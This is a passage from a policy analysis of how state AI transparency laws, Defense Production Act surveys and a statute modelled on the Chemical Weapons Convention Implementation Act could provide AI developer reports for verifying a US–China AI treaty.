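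SB 53 is currently much safer than those laws. It treats American and foreign developers alike, concerns public safety in the state, and does not appear to conflict with any international agreement. An AI treaty could change that. If the United States and China agreed to exchange test results confidentially, a company might argue under *Garamendi* that California could no longer make it publish a summary of the same results. The state could reply that its law protected Californians regardless of the treaty, and that *Medellín* limits the President's power to override state law on his own.

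A state that changed its law to help verify a treaty would weaken this defense. New York would be exercising an ordinary state power if it required reports on clusters to inform its own officials of the risks they faced, but an opponent could cite *Zschernig* if the state announced that the reports were meant to reassure China. Federal support would help New York, and the consent of Congress would help much more.

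### The Justice Department's task force

The Trump administration has threatened to challenge state AI laws in court. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he told the attorney general to set up a task force to do this. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created it on 9 January 2026 and wrote that its "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). That policy calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

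The task force can argue that a state law is illegal, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. None of these arguments looks easy to win against SB 53. Federal law has no comparable reporting duty that SB 53 could contradict. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected an interstate commerce challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

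Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force did not displace any state law. Airlines and car makers are free of many state rules because Congress passed statutes exempting them. The President's order instead relies on litigation and coordination within the executive branch. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, likewise argued in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that the President has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws without Congress. He overstated this slightly, since the Justice Department can sue when it believes a state law violates the Constitution. A judge would then decide the case under existing law, which the order does not change.

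By late November 2026 the task force did not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The administration had put more pressure on laws about discrimination. In July a federal proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In November the Justice Department set up a new task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated purpose is to police AI misuse, which is compatible with requiring companies to report incidents.

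Congress is a greater threat to the state laws because it can override them directly. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, also has a preemption clause.

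### Turning a federal standard into a duty

SB 53 already provides a way for federal and state rules to work together. The Office of Emergency Services may recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to follow that standard.

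State transparency laws could give the federal government an enforceable reporting requirement without an act of Congress. For example, CAISI could publish guidance asking developers to report, within 24 hours, every incident covered by SB 53 and any unauthorized access by an AI agent to an outside network. CAISI could not fine a company for ignoring the guidance. But if California recognized the guidance and OpenAI chose to follow it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty when OpenAI failed to report. Federal officials would receive the reports directly and could use them for the incident channel with China if federal law allowed it.

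Companies would have to opt in and could later withdraw, which weakens this approach. They would have little reason to accept a stricter federal standard unless it saved them work elsewhere. New York offers a similar choice but still requires a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the federal rules would also have to cover risk mitigation and independent audits. The outside audits promised in the White House accord would not satisfy Illinois unless a federal agency adopted them in at least a guidance document. California's arrangement covers only incidents, so it could not supply reports on clusters or training runs.

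The definitions in state transparency laws could be useful even if reports filed under those laws never reached a treaty partner. All three states use the same threshold and rule for adding up training compute, and companies are building their compliance systems around them. Congress could adopt those definitions in an implementing statute and add duties on clusters and planned runs, which the state laws lack. California has also made it easier to align its definitions with federal ones later. Each year, its Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definitions, follow federal definitions where they fit the law's purpose, and consider whether someone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

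In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. For treaty purposes, the most valuable choice would be for California to publish enough about the first year of filings to show which questions companies answered well and which should be changed in a federal law.

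## The case for a dedicated statute: the chemical weapons precedent

Every year, several hundred American businesses report their activities involving certain chemicals to the federal government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires these reports. Supporters of a similar statute for AI can argue that it would avoid the main weaknesses of the alternatives. A company could not object that treaty verification falls outside the statute's purpose, or stop reporting when it became inconvenient. Congress could also grant the powers to collect, inspect and share information in a single act, as it did for chemicals.

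Before settling on new reporting rules, federal officials considered whether existing ones would be enough. According to a 2025 BIS filing, *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, a Pentagon agency and Congress's technology advisers had both found that existing reports lacked the detail the treaty needed. Environmental rules left out some of the chemicals, applied to manufacturers but not to companies that processed or consumed the chemicals, and set later deadlines than the treaty's. The state AI laws leave similar gaps on clusters and training compute.

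### From the treaty to the company's form

The Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to show that their civilian industries are not making any. Article VI obliges each member state to make "annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities" to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them (quoted in OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Article VI binds governments, so the United States needed a domestic law to make its companies supply the information for its declarations.

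Section 401 of the Act (22 U.S.C. § 6741) provides that law. It requires the government to issue regulations for "each person located in the United States" who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a chemical the Convention covers, or proposes to. Those people must keep records, give officials access to them and submit reports. The same wording in an AI statute would cover a foreign company running a data center in Virginia, which BIS's 2024 AI proposal seems to have left out. Congress also limited what the government may demand to the minimum the OPCW needs to do its job.

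In June 1999, President Clinton issued *Executive Order 13128*, which made the State Department the "National Authority", the office that deals with the OPCW, and required the Commerce Department to write the reporting rules for State's approval. Unlike Biden in his AI order, Clinton was only assigning tasks that Congress had already approved to implement the treaty.

Commerce's rules, which begin at 15 CFR part 710, set out which forms a company must file and when. The company sends the forms to BIS, online or on paper, and BIS checks that they are complete and accurate. BIS then compiles the data for the State Department, which sends the national declaration to the OPCW. Makers of the least sensitive chemicals can file a "No Changes" certificate if nothing has changed since the previous year. In 2024, industry groups wanted a similar option for AI clusters they had already declared.

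### Which plants must declare

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. A fourth group, unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, covers a vast range of ordinary carbon compounds. The thresholds below come from the Convention itself, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* that BIS (then the Bureau of Export Administration) issued in 1999, and *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1997 law-firm advisory published by FindLaw.

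| Group | Example | A plant declares above | Routine inspections start above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams a year | The same amount |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and an ingredient of mustard gas | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
| Schedule 3 | Triethanolamine, used in soaps and cosmetics | 30 metric tons a year | 200 metric tons |
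| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 metric tons a year, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 metric tons |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the thresholds also apply to processing and consumption, and a plant must declare if it exceeded them in any of the previous three years. This lets the OPCW see when a plant's activity is falling as well as rising.

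A plant that produces 25 metric tons of triethanolamine in a year is below the 30-ton threshold and has nothing to declare. If it makes 45 tons the next year, it must declare that production, and it must also file in advance if it expects to exceed 30 tons again the following year. It still faces no routine OPCW inspections, which apply only to plants that produce more than 200 tons.

In section 402 of the Act, Congress added a reporting exemption for substances that contain less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. If a plant produced 45 tons of a mixture that was 70 percent triethanolamine, the company would not have to report it, even though the mixture would contain 31.5 tons of the chemical. Congress would face the same temptation to narrow a treaty's definitions in an AI statute, for example by excluding training runs spread across several data centers.

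### How an inspection works

OPCW inspectors make routine visits to check that earlier declarations were accurate. The 1997 advisory put their notice period at 24 hours for a Schedule 1 plant, 48 for Schedule 2 and 120 for Schedule 3. The State Department must send the owner written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. The notice names the inspectors and gives the reason for choosing the site. The President may object to an individual inspector, and no court can review that decision.

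Commerce officials lead the American team that escorts the inspectors around a commercial plant. The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to join them and bars staff from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. A company can therefore admit treaty inspectors without also admitting officials who might fine it for pollution. An AI statute could similarly exclude officials who enforce consumer protection or competition law.

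The inspectors may examine anything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records and controls. They may not examine research, pricing, personnel or patent data unless the Convention requires it. Copying these exclusions into an AI statute would cause a problem, because the record of a training run is itself research data. Congress would have to specify which parts of the record inspectors could see, such as when the chips were running and how many operations they performed, and which parts the company could withhold, such as the training method.

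The owner may refuse to let the inspectors in for any reason. The government must then ask a judge for an administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection that does not require evidence of a crime. The U.S. Code requires the judge to issue the warrant promptly if the government swears, among other things, that the Convention is in force for the United States, that the plant has to report, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. For most plants, the government must also show that the plant has had no more than one routine inspection that year. The Act makes it unlawful to willfully obstruct an authorized inspection, so the owner cannot lawfully keep the inspectors out once they have a warrant.

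A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any location, declared or not. If an American owner refuses one, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. This requirement could be a serious obstacle to inspections under an AI treaty. China might suspect that a building houses an undeclared cluster because of its electricity use and cooling equipment, but a judge might want more evidence before issuing a warrant.

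### What a company pays for refusing

Congress set a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 for each day that a person willfully blocks an inspection, and $5,000 for each willful failure to keep a record or submit a report. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the inflation-adjusted maximums as $48,119 and $9,624. They did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget office canceled that year's adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). Anyone who knowingly breaks these rules can also go to prison for up to a year, and a federal court can order a company to comply.

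At these rates, a company that kept inspectors out for a full year could owe about $17.6 million, while one that skipped four quarterly reports would owe at most $38,496. The second fine would be negligible for an AI developer conducting the large training run priced earlier at about $139 million, and the developer might rather pay it than reveal the run. Congress could copy the structure of the chemical penalties but would need much larger fines for failing to report, perhaps charged for each day a report was late.

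Other countries treated reporting failures more severely. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, compared Convention members' laws and found that Canada allowed fines of up to $500,000 and prison terms of up to five years. They warned that reporting duties without penalties merely encourage companies to report, and that penalties work only if a government is willing to pay for enforcement.

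### The power to refuse and the ban on exporting samples

Arms control specialists have long criticized two other parts of the Act. One allows the President to deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The other forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

Critics object to the first provision mainly because the Convention contains no such right of refusal. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but the government under suspicion cannot. A President who used the Act to refuse an inspection would therefore comply with US law but violate the treaty. Other governments could then claim the same exception, and one with a secret weapons program would have a strong incentive to call the suspect site sensitive.

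The ban on exporting samples makes it harder for other countries to trust the results. The Convention allows inspectors to send samples to OPCW-approved laboratories, so other governments do not have to rely on chemists from the country under inspection. If every country kept its samples at home, inspectors would lose some of that independence.

Defenders of the sample ban reply that a chemical sample can reveal a valuable formula, and that the Senate demanded the ban when it consented to the treaty. Inspectors can still analyze a sample at the plant or in an approved American laboratory. Defenders of the power to refuse can point out that the Act requires the President to use it only in ways consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons. Other governments would notice a refusal and could respond. Neither side has much experience to cite, because no government has publicly requested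 a challenge inspection under the Convention.

In an AI treaty, the President's power to refuse inspections would weaken verification more than the ban on taking samples abroad. Inspectors could examine many training logs on equipment inside the data center, and a ban on taking data abroad would help protect model weights from theft. But a President could plausibly say that almost any of the largest data centers affected national security, especially if its owner also worked for the Pentagon. Because the industry has so few companies, a handful of refusals could leave most of its computing power unchecked.

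### From signature to inspection

The United States ratified the Convention four years after signing it, and US companies did not have to declare anything until almost three years later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | The United States signs the Convention |
| 23 November 1993 | President Clinton submits it to the Senate |
| 24 April 1997 | The Senate consents to ratification |
| 29 April 1997 | The Convention enters into force |
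| 21 October 1998 | Congress enacts the Implementation Act |
| 25 June 1999 | Clinton signs Executive Order 13128 |
| 30 December 1999 | Commerce publishes its reporting rules |
| 30 March 2000 | Companies' first declarations fall due |
| 2000 | OPCW inspectors begin visiting American commercial plants |

The Commerce notice gave the year of the March deadline as 1999, evidently by mistake, since the notice appeared at the end of that year. Makers of Schedule 1 chemicals had already submitted their first declarations in February 2000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's final rules (2006).

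The delay put the United States in breach of a treaty it had strongly promoted. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation* reported that by June 1999 the country had been in violation for more than two years, because it had no national authority to prepare the industry declaration. After Congress acted, a dispute between the State and Commerce departments over their responsibilities added another six months of delay.

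A similar delay would do more harm in AI. Companies first had to file declarations 35 months after the Convention entered into force. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the rate MIRI cited, it would fall by a factor of about 21 in that time. Under an AI treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could then match the performance of a threshold-sized run with about 4.8 × 10^24 operations and would not have to declare the smaller run. Congress should therefore pass the implementing statute before the treaty takes effect, or in the same act that approves it.

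### What industry feared and what happened

In a 1997 FindLaw advisory, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro warned its clients that the Convention might be the most far-reaching weapons agreement in history. It said the Convention would affect makers of ballpoint pens, pesticides, paint and medicines, most of whom did not think they had anything to do with chemical weapons. The firm thought companies worried most about losing trade secrets and about intrusive inspections by foreigners. It considered trade restrictions and compliance costs less serious. The government officials it cited expected about 100 American facilities to pass the Schedule 2 thresholds and about 1,000 firms to pass the Schedule 3 threshold, and they estimated that the unscheduled group included about 3,000 manufacturers.

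The system turned out much smaller than the 1997 estimates, although the later figures do not measure quite the same thing. In an undated newsletter, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted just over 640 plant sites required to make declarations, and noted that fewer companies were handling declarable amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals than when the rules came out. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance* (2025), a summary of a Commerce notice, put the number of reporting businesses at about 725.

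Inspections are also rare for most plants. BIS said that 97 percent of the 640 sites, or about 620, were open to inspection. But under the Act, a judge can issue warrants for Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants only if the national total stays within 20 routine inspections a year. That limit would have allowed at most 520 inspections of these plants from 2000 through 2025. If all 620 sites were in these groups, the average plant could expect a visit about once every 31 years, but a small number handle Schedule 2 chemicals and can expect more frequent visits.

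Companies kept trying to limit what inspectors would see. During the 1999 rulemaking, one commenter wanted plant staff to decide which irrelevant equipment to cover before the inspectors arrived. Commerce gave that decision to the government's escort team because the Convention gives the state, not the company, the right to protect equipment. AI companies would probably ask to make the same decision about screens and documents in a data center.

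Despite their fear of losing trade secrets, companies have made few visible complaints since then. When Commerce asked for public comments on the reporting system in March 2025, nobody sent any. BIS describes its relationship with the industry as excellent, but it has an interest in saying so, and a company that had lost a secret might not want to publicize it. Even so, if the system had harmed hundreds of companies for 25 years, they would probably have told Commerce. Congress also requires the President to report to it each year on inspections, including their cost, possible industrial espionage and any company that claims to have lost trade secrets. An AI statute should require the same report, because AI developers will want evidence that the chemical industry's experience applies to them.

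### The nuclear statute of 2006

Congress reused this design in the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and wider access than its ordinary inspection agreements do. The act requires companies to report nuclear activities such as making certain equipment, and provides for inspections by consent or with a warrant. BIS runs the reporting system for private industry, and the eCFR lists a maximum civil penalty of $39,106 per violation.

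The United States signed the Protocol in 1998 but waited until January 2009 to bring it into force, after Congress had passed the statute and BIS had issued the regulations. The process took more than ten years, but the country avoided a breach like the one it had committed under the chemical treaty.

The Protocol also handles national security more openly than the CWC Implementation Act does. The agreement itself lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance, so the other parties knew about the exception from the start. They accepted it partly because the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had volunteered for inspections it did not have to allow. China would not accept an exclusion that applied only to American data centers, but the two governments could agree on a narrow exclusion for both, such as a fixed number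 of military clusters that each had declared to the other. That would be easier to defend than a power to refuse that appeared only in American law.

### How well the chemical model fits AI

At most 15 companies would have to report on AI, by BIS's 2024 estimate, compared with more than 640 chemical plant sites. The government could therefore check every declaration closely, and inspectors could visit every declared data center each year. Congress could also require a permit for each large cluster. According to Tanzman and Kellman, Japan and Australia used permits for chemical plants, and a permit system makes it easier to identify who has to report, though it can be bureaucratic and onerous. The paperwork would be manageable with 15 companies, but permits would raise a separate political argument about whether the government should license AI development.

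Secrets are also harder to keep when there are few companies. The State Department protects some chemical companies, such as those that only import or export a chemical, by sending the OPCW a national total without naming them. If only two AI companies conducted large training runs in a quarter and the government published the total computing power they used, either company could subtract its own figure to learn its rival's. Negotiators might have to report AI data in broad ranges or restrict even the totals to a few officials.

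The greater difficulty is that training produces software instead of tons of a substance. A chemical inspector can compare a plant's records with its raw materials, its tanks and a sample of what it makes. An AI developer can copy a trained model onto another machine in minutes, and the main evidence of how it trained the model is logs that it could alter. An annual visit would also do little to catch a 29-day training run. An AI treaty would need more frequent inspections than the Chemical Weapons Convention, or equipment that monitors computing clusters continuously.

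AI chips themselves are much easier to count, and a statute could treat them much as the Convention treats unscheduled chemicals. The Bureau of Export Administration explained in 1999 that plants must declare large amounts of these ordinary compounds so that those capable of making weapons can be identified. An AI statute could likewise require the owner of every large cluster to declare it, even if the cluster had only ever run finished models for customers. This would cover the cloud companies that the state laws leave out.

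The chemical rules also solve a problem that BIS left open in its 2024 proposal. In specified circumstances, a plant that expands its plans after filing them for the coming year must submit a declaration of "additionally planned activities". MIRI wanted a similar rule for unplanned training runs. The owner of a new Schedule 1 plant must also give 200 days' notice before production begins. That notice period would be too long for a training run but practical for a data center, which takes many months to build.

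Congress would have to treat AI thresholds differently from chemical ones. A metric ton of triethanolamine is as useful to a weapons maker now as it was in 1993, but 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model each year. The two governments would therefore need to revise their threshold often, and American law would need a way to incorporate the revisions. During the 1999 rulemaking, one commenter argued that later changes to the Convention's annexes should not apply automatically to American companies. Congress could meet that concern by letting BIS adopt a revised AI threshold after notice and comment, within upper and lower limits set in the statute.

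The chemical precedent is least helpful where it depends on a treaty, because no AI treaty exists. By 1998 Congress had a finished treaty, with lists of chemicals and detailed inspection rules, so it could require companies to report whatever the OPCW needed. An AI statute passed today could not refer to a treaty body or an agreed list of facts. Congress could wait for a treaty, but the chemical timetable shows the risk of waiting. It could instead pass a statute now that required American companies to report to BIS, authorized American officials to inspect them, and allowed the government to share specified facts once an agreement met certain conditions. Companies would then have working reporting systems before any treaty took effect. But Congress would have to guess what the treaty would require, and might have to amend the statute more than once.

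Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to accept the Convention, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with non-member countries. The industry's main trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify it. BIS still cites the trade restrictions as a reason for collecting the reports. If the United States stopped submitting declarations, other members could suspend its rights, and American companies might lose foreign customers. AI developers face no comparable penalty, so negotiators who wanted their support might have to offer something in return, such as easier sales of chips and AI services among member countries.

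## Whether a reporting duty would last

A treaty partner would need data about American AI companies every year, whoever was president. Chemical companies have filed their declarations under five presidents since 2000, but AI developers had to report under only one. Their duty began with BIS's survey of 26 January 2024 and ended less than a year later, on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

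### How the 2023 duty ended

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, through Executive Order 14148, which also canceled dozens of Biden's other orders and actions. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review their actions under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy. Neither step required a vote in Congress or a public comment period.

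BIS did not finalize the 2024 proposed rule. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, leaving the agency just over three months to answer the comments and issue a final rule before the new president took office. A proposed rule is not binding, so BIS could abandon it by doing nothing. BIS does not appear to have sent AI developers another compulsory survey since then.

A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove. BIS would have had to repeal it with another rule, and the Defense Production Act normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on one. Congress could have acted faster under the Congressional Review Act, which lets both chambers cancel a recent rule by simple majority, with no Senate filibuster, if the President signs the resolution. Republicans controlled both chambers in early 2025. After such a cancellation, an agency may not issue a substantially similar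 rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Missing the deadline may therefore have left BIS freer to act later, because a later administration can still revive the 2024 text.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the power to collect them. Congress had not changed section 705, and Trump kept Executive Order 13603, under which BIS conducts its surveys. If he signed an AI treaty, he could tell BIS to send out the 2024 questions again, and his successor could tell it to stop. Section 705 allows the President to obtain information but does not require him to, whereas the CWC Implementation Act requires the government to issue reporting rules. This difference should matter to a treaty partner as much as which questions BIS may ask.

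### An act that keeps expiring

The government's power to compel reports under section 705 of the Act is also temporary. Section 717, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter*, ends most of the Act on a fixed day unless Congress changes the date. It exempts only four sections, which limit wage and price controls, protect companies that obey orders under the Act from liability, allow voluntary agreements between companies, and provide for the review of foreign investment.

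The Act reached its expiry date on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it three times.

| Law | Enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Law that ended the 2025 shutdown | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defense authorization act | 18 December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 (probable) |

The first of these new dates comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the second from Counsel Stack. The third is very probably 11 December. According to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), the stopgap funds the government until that date and extends a broad range of programs. The Trucker lists defense production among them. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contained a section extending the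 Act, and several neighboring sections used 11 December.

Since 1950 Congress has reauthorized the Act about every 17 months on average, but not always on time. In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Research Service counted at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The first ran from October 1990 to August 1991, and Congress backdated the renewal to cover the gap. Congress also missed an expiry date of 1 March 1992 and did not act until 28 October, when it again backdated the renewal. Backdating can validate what officials did in the meantime, but a verifier still gets no data until companies file. Prosecutors also could not use it to charge a company for failing to report when no law required a report, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

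The second lapse began on 30 September 2025. Inside Government Contracts reported that the Act had expired as a government shutdown began, with no replacement in place. The shutdown lasted 42 days, from 1 October to 11 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, and the law that ended it also revived the Act. If BIS had finished its 2024 rule, companies' third-quarter notices would have come due during the lapse, on 15 October. The 29-day training run in the earlier example could have started and finished during the lapse.

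It is unclear whether a company could have ignored that October deadline. The President may use section 705 while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but section 717 ends the title that contains section 705 and makes no exception for it. The government could argue that the two-year clause would be pointless if the power ended with the rest of the Act. A company could reply that Congress named the sections it wanted to survive and left this one out.

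A court would probably try to give both sections some effect. It might give officials two years to finish investigations and close out old programs without letting them begin new ones. On that reading, a quarterly notice based on a rule already in force would be borderline. The government probably has the better argument in a six-week lapse, but a company that wanted to delay could sue, and the lawsuit would outlast the lapse.

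Another clause in section 717 would help the government less. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that contracts and "other obligation[s] entered into" under the Act before it expires continue afterwards. A supplier that accepted a defense order must still fill it. But a company does not enter into a reporting duty in the same sense, because the government imposes it. A general federal law preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary statute expires, so a company that skipped its July notice could still be punished after the Act lapsed in October.

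The law that protects companies when they share data about cyberattacks has had similar trouble. It lapsed during the 2025 shutdown and again early in 2026, and Congress then extended it only into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Most members of Congress appear to want a long-term renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held it up over free speech concerns. If an AI reporting duty had an expiry date, a single senator could hold up its renewal in the same way.

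The Act is next due to lapse on 11 December 2026. In Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expects a large year-end package, another stopgap lasting into January or March 2027, or a mix of both, and considers a partial shutdown possible. The annual defense authorization bill would be a natural place to renew the Act, as it was in December 2025, because Congress has passed one for 65 years in a row. The House approved its version in July 2026, but the Senate had not taken up its own, and the bill was still under negotiation at the start of December. If the Act lapsed and Congress had not revived it by 15 January, another notice on the 2024 schedule would come due while it was not in force.

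### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

The House Financial Services Committee approved a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026. The bill would move the expiry date to 30 September 2031, well into the next president's term. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress does not pass H.R. 7688 before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, members will have to reintroduce it.

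The bill would also amend section 705 to forbid the President to use it to obtain sensitive personal information, which would matter little to a verifier interested in chips and training runs. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000, but this would change nothing for a company, because general sentencing law already allows a fine of $200,000.

A change in wording could have a larger effect. Representative Warren Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add the Modernization Act to the annual defense bill. Section 705 now lets the President demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and the amendment would keep only "necessary". It would also limit industry studies to information "essential" to perform them, whereas the law now covers information obtained "in order to" perform them.

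Those deletions would weaken the government's arguments from *Loper Bright* and the tariff case, both of which depend on the discretionary wording. Under Davidson's text, BIS could still show that a study of the AI industry needs a count of its chips. BIS would have much more trouble defending a question that interested only the treaty partner, or explaining why a study needed the same figures every quarter. Congress could therefore pass an act that renews section 705 until 2031 but makes it less useful for a treaty.

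Other parts of the bill would help. A new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology, within the interagency committee that coordinates use of the Act, would analyze how technologies such as AI affect national defense. BIS could describe its reports as data for that continuing work, which would partly answer the objection that a study must end. The bill would also let the President require companies to put defense orders first only during declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Companies that feared another threat like Hegseth's might then answer surveys more openly. Davidson's text would send every lawsuit challenging an action under the Act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so BIS would learn sooner whether judges accepted its reading of the Act.

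The House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee are responsible for the Act. When they renew it, their members mostly argue about minerals, munitions and medical supplies. Elizabeth Warren, who accused Hegseth of trying to extort American companies, is the Banking Committee's senior Democrat and would be in line to chair it in the next Congress. She may well support renewal, but she has reason to ask for tighter limits first.

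### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Congress could avoid the expiry date by creating a separate duty for AI developers. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill has 11 cosponsors from both parties. It would require developers to undergo independent audits, carry out ongoing safety assessments and report AI incidents, including cybersecurity incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

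These duties resemble those in the Illinois law more than those in the 2024 proposed rule. They could supply reports for the incident channel with China and better evidence about dangerous abilities. The government would not learn from any of them alone how many chips a company owned or how many operations it had used for training. The emergency power might lead to that information indirectly, because the Secretary must know about a dangerous model used only inside a company before restricting it. That would give Commerce a reason, independent of any defense study, to ask about unreleased models.

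*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, which would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. A treaty limiting that practice would need such disclosures, because counting chips would not reveal whether people or AI systems had designed a new model.

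Trahan would also narrow the preemption clause so that it displaced only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress instead displaced every state law on frontier AI and a later president stopped enforcing the federal act, the preemption clause would still prevent California from filling the gap. Under Trahan's version, California could keep enforcing any stricter duty of its own. The bipartisan House draft would ban state enforcement for three years, during which a treaty partner would have to rely on the federal government alone.

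Other proposals go further on particular points. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of an autonomous agent or when a critical safeguard fails, which is close to what the incident channel needs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and has just won a seat in the House, proposes independently verified federal safety standards with fines for breaking them. These proposals are described as having domestic aims, and neither they nor the FRONTIER Act appear to authorize the government to give a company's reports to a treaty partner.

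### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. New members will take their seats in January 2027, and Democratic leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. Members of both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems fail.

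Democrats have enough seats to pass a bill in the House but not to enact one over Trump's objection. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring therefore expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Committees may also compete for control of the subject. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single House panel on AI, which would take matters away from their committees.

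A treaty could make it easier to get enough votes for the statute. If Trump signed a treaty with China and wanted it to work, he would have no reason to veto the statute implementing it. If all senators voted, consenting to the treaty would take 67 votes, the same number as overriding a veto, so any treaty that won consent would already have enough support in the Senate for the statute. Support in the House would be less certain because the House doesn't vote on treaties.

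### How a permanent statute can still fail

A statute without an expiry date stays in force until Congress repeals it. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act has lasted 28 years, through changes of party in the White House and both chambers of Congress. A president who disliked an AI reporting law could not revoke it alone, but might be able to stop collecting the reports.

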